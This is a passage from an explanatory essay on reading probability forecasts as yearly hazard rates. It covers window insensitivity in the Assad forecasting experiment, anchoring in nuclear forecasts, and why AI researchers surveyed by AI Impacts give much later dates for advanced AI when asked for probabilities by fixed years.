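|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate in each period | 2056.7 | 70% | 2.6% before, 2.7% after |
| Straight-line cumulative curve | 2057.5 | 69% | 3.0% before, 2.2% after |
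| Rate moves in straight lines, starting at 1.0% | 2056.6 | 72% | 2.8% |
| Rate moves in straight lines, starting at 1.7% | 2055.7 | 70% | 3.5% |

The median differs by at most two years between methods, and the chance by 2080 by at most three percentage points. The rate at a particular moment is much less certain. The straight-line rate starts at 1.7%, climbs to 3.5% in 2050 and falls to 1.9% by 2065, but this peak comes entirely from the method. Constant rates jump from 1.7% to 2.6% in 2039, although no expert said that anything would happen that year. It is safer to treat each rate as an average over its period, without assuming how the rate changes within that period.

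### Beliefs that look odd as rates

Negative rates are the easiest fault to spot. If a forecaster gives 30% by June and 25% by December, the recipe returns a rate of about −0.14 a year, which is impossible. MathWorks' *Bootstrapping from Inverted Market Curves*, a guide to financial software, warns that extreme market prices can produce negative rates and that users must then judge whether the numbers are useful.

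Suppose in 2026 a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance by 2030, 60% by 2032 and 65% by 2050. The probabilities rise with each deadline, but the rates they imply are 2.6% a year until 2030, 41% a year for the next two years and 0.7% a year after that. This could make sense for a treaty with a ratification vote planned for 2031. For an invention, it would be hard to explain why the rate is so much higher in those two years.

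The second forecaster's rates fall from 8.9% a year to 3.4% and then 0.2%. The last rate means that if the event has not happened by 2040, it has only a 10% chance of happening in the following sixty years. The forecaster may believe that, perhaps because the event depends on a temporary opportunity. But it is at least as likely that the forecaster meant "55% by 2100" loosely, as "a bit more than by 2040", and would change one of the numbers on hearing the 10%.

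A forecast that adds ten percentage points every decade implies a rate that rises from 1.1% a year in the first decade to 6.9% in the ninth, even though it looks neutral between decades. Someone who expects the same danger or the same rate of progress in every decade should give a curve that flattens.

A changing rate therefore needs a reason, and there are several good ones. Rates rise when something has to build up first. Baker and Capponi (2026), in *Multi-Credit Calibration via Elastically Stopped Lévy Processes*, extracted default rates from daily credit default swap prices for large North American companies between 2021 and 2025. For companies with good credit ratings, the rates rose with the length of the contract. A healthy company is unlikely to fail next month, but it may run into trouble over the years. The rate also rises for an invention that still needs several earlier inventions,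 or one that depends on a steadily growing research effort.

Yearly rates fall as the deadline gets later when the danger or opportunity is greatest now. Baker and Capponi looked for days on which one-year protection against a company's default cost more per year than five-year protection. In their first two years of data, they found 382 such cases among companies with low credit ratings and none among well-rated ones. More than 95% of the 382 involved companies rated in the CCC range, near the bottom of the scale, and most cases in each year came from companies that later filed for bankruptcy. The next few months are critical for such a company, and its prospects improve if it survives them.

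Baker and Capponi tested this explanation by comparing models. A model in which a company's distress could only accumulate reproduced none of the 382 cases. Another model let distress subside between shocks and also included some random movement. They fitted its fixed parameters to the first year, then updated only each company's current level of distress. This model reproduced 197 of the 212 cases in the second year.

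A yearly rate can also fall even if the underlying risk stays constant. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a problem is easy or very hard will give a higher rate for the near future than for later, because a problem that is still unsolved after decades is probably hard. In *Understanding the shape of the hazard rate*, Aalen makes the related point that the shape of a population's hazard rate need not show how risk changes over time for any individual in it.

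A *hump*, with rates that rise and then fall, often comes from a process that has to reach a threshold. Aalen's example is divorce, which becomes more likely for some time after the wedding and then less likely. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, explain such patterns with an unseen quantity that wanders until it first crosses a threshold. If it starts some way off, it can't cross at once, so the early rate is low. Later, many paths cross and the rate rises. After that, most of the remaining paths have wandered away from the threshold, so the rate falls.

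The yearly rate implied by the experts' AGI forecast rises slightly, from 1.7% to 2.7%, and then falls to 2.0%. The early rise fits a view in which some technical obstacles remain, and the later fall fits doubt about whether systems will ever meet such a strict definition at that cost. But the last rate is an average over 35 years, so it could equally reflect a slow decline throughout or a high rate in the 2070s followed by a rate near zero. Also asking the experts for the chance of AGI by 2080 would help distinguish these two patterns.

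## How people judge short and long forecast windows

If the yearly rate implied by a forecast drops sharply after the first deadline, the forecaster may really believe the event becomes less likely after that date. The drop may also come from *window insensitivity*, the habit of giving nearly the same probability for a short period and a long one. Forecasts with this error usually still give later deadlines higher probabilities, so the error is visible only in the size of the increase.

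### The Assad experiment

The best-known test comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts for the project. Each year, the project called the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together in teams.

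The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that forecasters would hardly notice the length of the forecast period. Earlier experiments had found that people would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds, and he expected them to treat time the same way. Barbara Mellers, one of the project's leaders, tested the prediction. As Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner recount in *Superforecasting* (2015), one randomly chosen group estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and a separate group estimated the chance for six months. The last two columns below are calculated from the groups' answers.

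| Group | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 6 months at a constant hazard rate | Implied chance in months 4 to 6, if the regime survives the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |

At a constant hazard rate, a regime with a 60% chance of surviving three months has a 36% chance of surviving six, and so a 64% chance of falling within six months. Taken literally, the regular forecasters' numbers imply that the hazard rate drops by a factor of 30 after three months. The superforecasters, whose performance surprised Kahneman, gave numbers that imply a drop of about a third.

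The Assad question is an extreme case. On the other questions Mellers tested, regular forecasters did respond to the scope of the question, but too little. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to time, region and quantity among the skills superforecasters acquired.

### Could such a small gap be right?

A constant hazard rate is only a benchmark. A forecaster might expect a decisive battle for the capital within weeks, after which the winner would be safe for some time. If the forecaster doesn't know how fragile the regime is, the rate should fall over time, as it does for a problem of unknown difficulty.

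A simple model shows how strong such beliefs would have to be. Suppose the regime is either fragile, with the same chance of falling in each three-month period, or secure, with no chance of falling within six months. Let $w$ be the chance that it is fragile and $q$ the chance that a fragile regime survives three months. Then

$$F(3) = w(1-q), \qquad F(6) = w(1-q^2), \qquad q = \frac{F(6)}{F(3)} - 1.$$

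The superforecasters' answers give $w = 0.375$ and $q = 0.6$, which fit someone who thinks the regime has a 37.5% chance of being fragile and that a fragile regime has a 40% chance of falling in each three-month period. That is a reasonable view of a civil war. The regular forecasters' answers give $w = 0.41$ and $q = 0.025$, so a fragile regime would have a 97.5% chance of falling within three months. It is hard to think of evidence in early 2012 that could have supported such precise timing.

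Disagreement within a group also lowers the benchmark. A person who says 40% for three months should say 64% for six, but a group that averages 40% for three months should average somewhat less than 64% for six. If everyone assumes a constant hazard rate, the group's benchmark is 64% minus the variance of the three-month answers. With a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, it drops to 58%. A benchmark of 41% would require a standard deviation of 48 points, which is possible only if nearly everyone answered close to 0% or 100%.

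The two groups also contained different people, so some of the gap between 58% and 41% could be due to chance. With 100 people in each group and the same spread of answers, chance would typically move the gap by about four points, much less than the 17 observed.

These results don't show which of the two answers was wrong. If 41% was a sensible forecast for six months, the three-month forecast should have been about 23%, so the regular forecasters may have gone too high for the short window rather than too low for the long one. The regime survived until December 2024, so lower forecasts did better for both windows, but a single event is weak evidence of what the right probabilities were.

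### Judging the story instead of the window

The usual explanation is *attribute substitution*, in which people unknowingly replace a hard question with an easier one. In early 2012, a forecaster judging whether Assad would fall could weigh his well-armed loyalists and regional allies against army defections and fighting near the capital. If the two sets of considerations seemed about equally strong, an answer near 50% would feel right. But none of these considerations is specific to a time period, so weighing them produces the same answer for three months as for six.

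Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares this with another exercise, in which some people judge the chance that a flood will kill 1,000 people somewhere in North America in the next thirty years. Others judge the chance that an earthquake will collapse a dam and cause such a flood. The second event must be less likely because it is a special case of the first, but it makes a better story, so people who judge by the story can give it a higher probability. Similarly, a longer window makes an event more likely without improving the story.

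Rounding is another possible cause. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters used 22 different probabilities on average in the tournament's second year, about as many as there are multiples of 5% from 0% to 100%. Rounding can easily hide the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance. But it can't explain the Assad result, because 40% and 64% are still far apart when rounded to the nearest 10%.

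People may also say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. Suppose half of each group did this, while the other half gave 30% for three months and the matching 51% for six. The averages would be 40% and 50.5%, so these answers would hide half of the expected 21-point increase.

Each forecaster in the experiment answered for only one window, so no individual contradicted themselves. A regular forecaster who said 40% for three months might have said 60% for six if asked about both, because the second question would have drawn attention to the time. The experiment measures how people judge a single deadline, which is often how they are asked to forecast. This is a hard test, because the superforecasters had to consider the length of the window without a second one for comparison.

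### The same people, several windows

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, analysed forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. These forecasters did see several windows. They gave the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The instructions reminded forecasters that cumulative risk can never fall, but let them decide how fast it should rise.

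These forecasters did respond to the length of the window. Their average forecast rose by four percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another eight between 10 and 25. To see whether this was enough, Tetlock and colleagues took each five-year forecast and extended it at a constant rate:

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n,$$

where $f$ is the chance in one period and $n$ is the number of periods. A 10% chance in five years becomes 19% in ten years and 41% in twenty-five. The actual forecasts differed from this formula by eight percentage points on average, and from simple addition by ten. Among forecasts that started at 10% or more, most then rose too slowly.

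Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people settle on a first number and then adjust it too little. In their account, the first number comes from a judgment about a country's character, for example that its government is aggressive. Such a judgment doesn't translate naturally into a probability, and people don't expect it to change over time. Once they have turned it into a probability for the first five years, they keep their later estimates too close to that number. The adjustment part of this explanation can't apply to the Assad experiment, in which nobody had an earlier answer to adjust.

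The evidence for anchoring is weaker than it looks. Forecasters could only answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of the answers were zero. Someone who thought the risk was 4% over five years had to round it down to 0%, but could correctly enter 20% for twenty-five years. Selecting the forecasts that started at 10% or more also picks out some that were high by accident, and their later values would look too low even if nobody had anchored. The risk may also not have been constant. Tetlock and colleagues reject that explanation for 1997 to 2022, but only three of the countries on their nuclear lists went on to declare themselves nuclear powers, two in 1998 and one in 2006, which is too few to show whether the rate was steady.

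The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Eleven of the 34 were experts on nuclear proliferation. The table compares each group's average answers with what its ten-year answer would imply at a constant rate.

| Window | Experts' answer | Experts' ten-year rate continued | Non-experts' answer | Non-experts' ten-year rate continued |
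|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' answers stay fairly close to a constant rate. The non-experts gave a risk more than twice as high as the experts' for the next ten years, but almost the same risk for the century. They may have believed that the danger was greatest in the first decade, and disagreement among them would lower their benchmark, as in the Assad experiment. But if they were insensitive to the length of the window, it was mainly their short-term forecast that was less accurate as a result.

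### Small risks that add up

Psychologists have studied the same arithmetic with everyday risks, such as repeatedly driving without a seat belt. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in thirty years. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that give wrong answers for such a risk. Averaging the yearly chances gives 1%, however long the period. Adding them is nearly right over a few years but gives 100% over a century, when the correct figure is 63%.

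People underestimate accumulated risk on average, but the average may describe few of them. *Narrative visualizations*, a study of how to present small risks that build up, notes that the average may combine some people who underestimate severely with others who overestimate slightly. It also notes that the correct total can seem so implausible that people who see it distrust the data.

*Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* found a similar mixture for a risk that builds up with the number of people present instead of the number of years. About 4,800 people guessed the risk of exposure to the virus at events of various sizes. Their guesses were too low by 2.5 percentage points on average, a very small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation). Individual errors were large in both directions, even though the website showed the correct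 answers on another page.

People's average error can be small even if they can't do the calculation. When it is small, raising everybody's long-term forecasts to correct them would make many of them worse.

### Splitting a period into parts

Asking about shorter periods and adding up the risk for people may help if they struggle to do it themselves, but splitting a question can also change the total. Tetlock warns that forecasters who imagine one scenario after another can give too much probability to each, until the probabilities add up to more than 100%. The same could happen with years. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the next decade might say 5% for each year when asked about them in turn, which implies about 40% for the decade.

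There is also evidence of the opposite effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes a bias that Karmarkar and Kupor demonstrated in 13 experiments. In one example, people learn that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection. Some also learn how this total divides among kinds of flea, such as 10% from one and 8% from another. This breakdown makes the infection seem less likely, although the total is the same.

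The two effects may differ because people who have to invent a probability for every part are reluctant to go very low, whereas people who read a list of small probabilities respond to how small each one is. If this also applies to periods of time, asking forecasters for ten yearly probabilities would raise the total, and telling them that the risk is 2% a year would make the ten-year risk seem lower than 18%. The flea experiments divided a risk by cause, not by time, so extending their results to periods is a guess.

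### What reduces the error

The easiest remedy is to ask for several windows together. In another of Tetlock's classes, Kahneman suggested that people's first estimate of a probability is coarse, but that they can judge the size of an adjustment much more finely. Tetlock agreed and gave the example of a forecaster who lowers a candidate's chances from 60% to 58% after some mildly bad news, but who could not have arrived at 58% from scratch. People who forecast a second window can adjust from their first answer. This seems to have helped in the nuclear forecasts, where the averages rose clearly with the length of the window, but the first answer may still have too much influence. Asking half the forecasters about the longest window first would show how much the first answer affects the rest.

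Another remedy is to start from a rate, which makes the forecaster account for the length of the window. The blog Slate Star Codex illustrates this with the chance of a war between North and South Korea that kills more than 1,000 people. A poor forecaster might reason that North Korea is "pretty crazy" and say 90%. A better one would note that the two countries last fought about fifty years earlier, which suggests a chance of at most about 20% per decade, and would then adjust for current conditions, though that adjustment can still be wrong. At a constant rate, 20% per decade means about 4% in two years and 36% in twenty.

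Training improves forecasts in general, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect on this error. The Good Judgment Project's course taught forecasters to look at several classes of similar events before the details of the case, to average different estimates and to use decision trees. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Superforecasters had also practised on hundreds of questions, worked in strong teams and scored higher on intelligence tests than other forecasters, so we can't credit the course alone for their better handling of the Assad question.

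Correcting window-insensitive forecasts mechanically, by extending the short-term answer at a constant rate, can make them less accurate. The regular forecasters put the chance of Assad's regime falling at 40% for the shorter window and 41% for six months. The correction would have raised the six-month forecast to 64%. Because the regime did not fall, the squared error would have risen from 0.17 to 0.41. Tetlock and colleagues note that when a forecaster starts too high, adjusting too little afterwards can make the later forecast more accurate.

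In his third class, Tetlock argued that someone who gives the same probability of being paralysed in a car accident in the next week and in the next year has given incoherent forecasts, and that coherence is necessary for accuracy. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that such a person "could still be pretty good". Axelrod is right that either forecast may be accurate on its own, but both cannot be accurate unless the risk disappears after a week.

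People who combine forecasts can give more weight to forecasters whose own answers are consistent, without changing anyone's numbers. Mellers, Baker and colleagues cite studies in which participants first took coherence tests. Weighting their forecasts by the results made the combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. The tests covered probability in general, but questions that pair a short window with a long one would be easy to add.

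### Language models

Recent tests of language models are related to this error but don't measure it. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about stock returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead and found about the same amount of incoherence at each distance (0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 on their scale). But each question was about the return on a single day, not whether something would happen by that day. There is no reason to expect the probability of a particular one-day return to grow with the distance, so the results don't show whether the models give long windows enough extra probability.

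*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether 30 models consider a stated time horizon when choosing between a short-term and a long-term option. Anthropic's Claude models picked the long-term option at most 3% of the time for every horizon under ten years, and 99% of the time at ten years. The paper concludes that they applied a cutoff rather than working out what each option could deliver in the time available. One small Qwen model chose the long-term option about half the time for horizons of one to five years, because its choice depended on the order of the options.

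These were choices rather than probabilities, and a model that uses a cutoff when choosing might still reason properly about probabilities. The Assad design would test this directly by asking a model about three months in one chat and six months in another, over many questions, and comparing the increase in probability with what a plausible hazard rate allows. The chats need to be separate because models contradict themselves much less when they see related questions together.

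## Asking AI researchers for probabilities or for years

In the Assad experiment, both groups gave probabilities, and only the length of the window differed. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a related experiment on AI researchers since 2016. It gives some researchers a set of dates and asks for probabilities, and gives others a set of probabilities and asks for dates. If people read their answers off one cumulative curve, the two groups should describe roughly the same curve. But the researchers who supply probabilities put advanced AI about twice as far away as those who supply dates.

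### How the survey works

The experiment is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a 2024 round and summarizes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The figures below are from 2023 unless another year is given.

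Half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within given numbers of years (the *fixed-years framing*). The other half gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having reached it (the *fixed-probabilities framing*). Either way, each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability over time for each milestone.

The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 people answered this question, and the fixed time spans were 10, 20 and 40 years.

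Each respondent saw only one framing throughout the survey, which was meant to reduce confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Assignment was random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same beliefs on average. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so too few people skipped questions to explain a large difference between the groups' answers.

To turn three points into a complete curve, Grace and colleagues fit a *gamma distribution* to each person's answers. This is a standard family of curves for waiting times, with density

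$$f(t) \propto t^{k-1} e^{-t/\theta}.$$

The number $k$ sets the shape of the curve, and $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis. If $k$ is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If $k$ is above 1, the rate rises towards $1/\theta$, and if $k$ is below 1, it falls towards $1/\theta$. A gamma curve therefore cannot represent a hazard rate that rises and then falls. It also always approaches 100%, so it leaves no probability that the event never happens.

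With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points, so it is fitted by minimising the total squared error in the probabilities. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, found that this sometimes distorts a respondent's view badly. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, the average over all respondents hardly changed.

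The last step is to average everyone's probability for each year. A few confident answers can raise this average a lot, so it doesn't reflect the view of a typical researcher. In the fixed-years group, the average chance given for high-level machine intelligence within 10 years was 18%, but the median was 10%.

### Twice as far away

The average curve reaches 50% after 34 years, in 2057, for the fixed-years group and after 17 years, in 2040, for the fixed-probabilities group. The survey's published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends on how many people got each framing. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years the published date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

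Grace and colleagues also got later forecasts in 2016 and 2022 when they gave researchers fixed years and asked for probabilities. AI Impacts (2017) reports the same effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, in tests made while preparing the 2016 survey. The effect therefore isn't limited to people who know a lot about AI.

The difference is just as clear in the original answers, before any curve fitting. The table shows the median, 15th percentile and 85th percentile answers about high-level machine intelligence for each group, from Adamczewski's reanalysis. High probabilities correspond to early dates, so the table pairs the 85th percentile of the probabilities with the 15th percentile of the years, and vice versa.

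| Position in the group | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expects it early | 50%, 75%, 95% | 2, 7, 15 |
| Median | 10%, 30%, 50% | 5, 20, 50 |
| Expects it late | 0%, 4%, 10% | 20, 50, 100 |

When researchers are asked for the probability by fixed years, the median answers put a 10% chance 10 years away and a 50% chance 40 years away. When they are asked for the year that matches a fixed probability, the medians are 5 and 20 years. Among those who expect it late, a 10% chance is 40 years away with fixed years and 20 with fixed probabilities. The gap is smaller among those who expect it early, who put a 50% chance 10 years away with fixed years and 7 with fixed probabilities.

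### The yearly rates behind the answers

The median answers also imply different term structures:

| Framing | Period | Survival probability at start and end | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | Years 1 to 10 | 100% to 90% | 1.1% |
| Fixed years | Years 11 to 20 | 90% to 70% | 2.5% |
| Fixed years | Years 21 to 40 | 70% to 50% | 1.7% |
| Fixed probabilities | Years 1 to 5 | 100% to 90% | 2.1% |
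| Fixed probabilities | Years 6 to 20 | 90% to 50% | 3.9% |
| Fixed probabilities | Years 21 to 50 | 50% to 10% | 5.4% |

Only the fixed-probabilities answers imply a hazard rate that rises in every period. Taken literally, this means that group expects AI research to get steadily closer to success. The fixed-years answers imply a hazard rate that rises to a peak in the second decade and then falls.

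Rounding alone could have produced the hump, though. If the median for 20 years had been 25% instead of 30%, the fixed-years rates would have been 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.0%, which also rise throughout. The two groups also answered about different parts of the curve. The fixed-years group gave no probabilities for dates after year 40, whereas the 5.4% rate depends on the date the other group gave for a 90% chance.

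The difference in level is much harder to explain by rounding. At year 20 the two medians are 30% and 50%. The fixed-years group has a 50% survival probability at year 40, and the fixed-probabilities group has 10% at year 50. For survival to fall from 50% to 10% in that decade, the hazard rate would have to jump to 16% a year.

### Why medians can't create the gap

The median of some probabilities can be compared with the median of some dates, but with averages, the typical date need not match the typical probability. For example, the average number of years that respondents gave for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

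Suppose three people give a 10%, a 50% and an 80% chance that an event happens within 20 years. The median is 50%. If each person has one continuous, rising probability curve, the first person's curve must reach 50% after year 20, the second's at year 20 and the third's before it. The median date for a 50% chance is therefore year 20, so both medians give the same point on the graph.

The argument works for any number of people. Let $F_i(t)$ be person $i$'s probability by date $t$, and $Q_i(p)$ the earliest date by which that person's probability reaches $p$. Then

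$$F_i(t) \ge p \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Q_i(p) \le t.$$

So the share of people who give at least probability $p$ by date $t$ equals the share whose date for $p$ is no later than $t$. If one share is half, so is the other. With an even number of people, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle answers, which can cause a small discrepancy between the two medians. Among hundreds of respondents, it would not cause a discrepancy of a factor of two. Adamczewski believed that the two medians agree but had not written down a proof.

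The same reasoning justifies pairing the 15th percentile of the probabilities with the 85th percentile of the dates in the table above. It also leaves only two possible explanations for the gap. Either people don't use the same curve to answer both framings, or the two groups happened to hold different beliefs, which is very unlikely given that assignment was random and three surveys found the same result.

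### Testing the explanations

Window insensitivity is probably not the only cause of the difference, though it is an obvious candidate because only the fixed-years group has to judge how much probability a longer window adds. People who neglect the length of the window should give probabilities that are too high for short windows, too low for long ones, or both. If nothing else were involved, the two groups' curves should therefore cross or at least meet for short windows. But the fixed-years group is already lower there, with a median of 10% for 10 years, a probability that the other group reaches after 5 years.

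The fixed-years answers don't look insensitive to the length of the window, either. At a constant hazard rate, a 10% chance in 10 years would become 19% in 20 years and 34% in 40. The median answers were higher, at 30% and 50%. The researchers may expect the rate to rise, so these figures don't rule out some insensitivity. These respondents also saw three windows together, which makes the length hard to overlook.

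Another possibility is *anchoring*, in which people's answers shift towards a number in the question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared the same two ways of asking in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. One group named values that they thought the true answer had only a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. A second group was given the first group's median values and judged the odds. If the framing made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1.

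Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people who name a value start from their best estimate and don't move far enough from it, so their range is too narrow. People who judge the odds of a given value may start from even odds and stay too close to them. If the same happens with dates, the fixed-probabilities framing should give a steep curve and the fixed-years framing a flat one.

The survey's question about automating every occupation fits that prediction fairly well. Among people who expected it early, both groups gave a 10% chance within 10 years, but the fixed-years group gave 60% within 50 years while the fixed-probabilities group gave 90% within 35. For high-level machine intelligence, however, the median curves are already far apart at 10%, where a pull towards 50% should have raised the fixed-years answers. So this kind of anchoring can explain a difference in steepness, but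 not why the whole fixed-years curve comes later.

The years in the question could also act as anchors. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may infer that the people who wrote the survey consider decades the natural scale. AI Impacts could test this by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If the offered years matter, the two fixed-years groups should give different probabilities for 10 and 20 years.

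The fixed-probabilities framing may also suggest that the milestone is bound to be reached. Someone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it never will be has no year to give for 90%. They may enter a huge number, as some respondents apparently did, or answer as if the milestone were certain to be reached eventually.

This second reading could produce a large gap. Suppose the typical respondent gives "never" a 40% chance. Someone who assumes it will happen divides every probability by 0.6, which turns the fixed-years medians of 10%, 30% and 50% into 17%, 50% and 83%. These are close to the fixed-probabilities results, especially for the two later dates. If we fill in that curve at constant rates between its three dates, it gives 26%, 50% and 83% for the same years.

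But for this explanation to work, the typical respondent would have to doubt very strongly that machines will ever do every task, and the survey didn't ask for the chance of "never". The explanation also fails for easier milestones. The fixed-years group's median forecast for the automation of retail salespeople was 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073, which leaves at most 10% for "never". Removing that 10% would raise the 2043 figure only to 56%. Yet about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a date earlier than 2043 for a 50% chance. Assuming that the event will happen may add to the gap for the hardest milestones, but it can't be the general cause.

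Studies of work estimates show that giving people a fixed amount of time can make them more optimistic, the opposite of what happens in the AI survey. In *The effects of request formats on judgment-based effort estimation*, Magne Jørgensen and Torleif Halkjelsvik (2010) asked some software professionals how many hours a piece of work would take, and others how much of it could be completed in a given number of hours. The second group was much more optimistic. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik also attribute their result to anchoring, since a small time budget makes the work seem small.

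None of these mechanisms alone explains all the results. Several may operate together, and their relative importance may differ between milestones. Experiments that vary one feature at a time, such as the years offered or the option to answer "never", would be more informative than repeating the same comparison.

### What two groups show about one person

As in the Assad experiment, nobody answered both versions of a question, so the gap doesn't show that any particular researcher is incoherent. We can still estimate the minimum share who would have contradicted themselves if asked both. In the fixed-years group, at least a quarter gave retail salespeople a 30% chance or less of becoming automatable by 2043, so their 50% dates should all be after 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% gave a 50% date that late. The answers of at least one researcher in ten must therefore depend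 on the framing. About 390 people in each group answered this question, so chance would rarely produce a difference of ten percentage points.

The true share could be much larger. If the framing moved everyone's answer moderately, many people's answers would shift without crossing the line at 50% in 2043. The calculation can't distinguish a small shift in everyone's answers from a large shift in a few, or identify who shifted.

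Asking one person both questions on the same page would probably make the forecasts more coherent, but it would hide the effect the survey was designed to measure. A compromise would be to ask the second question at the end of the survey, without showing respondents their first answers, and then let them reconcile the two sets.

Researchers can be recontacted for such a test. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that matched 49 people's answers to those they had given three years earlier. A test that compares framings should recontact people after days rather than years, because over years they could change their minds, and that change would be hard to separate from the effect of the question.

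### Is either framing more accurate?

AI Impacts says it does not know which framing produces more reliable answers, and the experiments on other subjects don't settle the question. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues found a slight advantage for giving probabilities, which is some reason to prefer fixed years, but their participants weren't forecasting an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

Tversky and Kahneman found errors with both methods. In their experiment, events that were 10% likely according to the first group's values happened in 24% of cases, so the group's ranges were too narrow. The second group gave such events an average probability of 34%, and they happened in 26% of cases, so its probabilities were closer to the truth but too cautious. If AI forecasts have the same errors, the true curve should be flatter than the one from fixed probabilities and steeper than the one from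 fixed years. That still wouldn't determine where the middle of the curve belongs.

Recent AI progress gives the fixed-probabilities framing a temporary advantage. Todd compared predictions with events and found that AI researchers had mostly expected too little progress, which means a question that produces earlier dates will tend to score better. Even a bad change would have the same advantage if it moved everyone's forecasts earlier, so success over a few years of fast progress doesn't show that the framing helps people think.

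The survey's 39 shorter-term tasks could provide a better test, because respondents forecast them in both framings and many should be resolved within about a decade. Researchers could check whether AI can do about half of the tasks by the dates respondents gave for a 50% chance, and whether it can do about 30% of the tasks given a 30% chance within 10 years by the end of that period. But the tasks aren't independent. Although they range from folding laundry to writing a hit song, faster AI progress overall would bring most of them forward together, so 39 outcomes would provide far less evidence than 39 unrelated events.

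Until there is such evidence, it is safer to report the two framings separately as well as together. The single date of 2047 doesn't show that the same population gives 2040 or 2057, depending on how the question is framed.

### All tasks and all occupations

Changing the description of the event produces an even larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, while others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reach 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues report that the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

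An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself a complicated task. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. By the nesting rule, the chance of full automation by any date should then be at least roughly as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers point the other way in both framings:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
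|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, since a war or an economic collapse might delay automation, but not much of it. If there is a 30% chance of automating every task within 20 years without a disruption, then a 2% chance overall would require at least a 93% chance of disruption, which hardly anyone can have meant.

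The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. This draws attention to the hardest case, which machines must be able to do before full automation can happen. People who read "every task" without these earlier questions may picture typical tasks instead. Asking about full automation of occupations without the earlier questions would show how much they matter.

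The two wordings may also mean different things to respondents. "Task" can suggest something short and well defined, like an item in an AI benchmark, while an occupation also involves responsibility, long projects and dealing with other people. A respondent who excludes these from "every task" has answered about a different event, so their answers don't break the nesting rule. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

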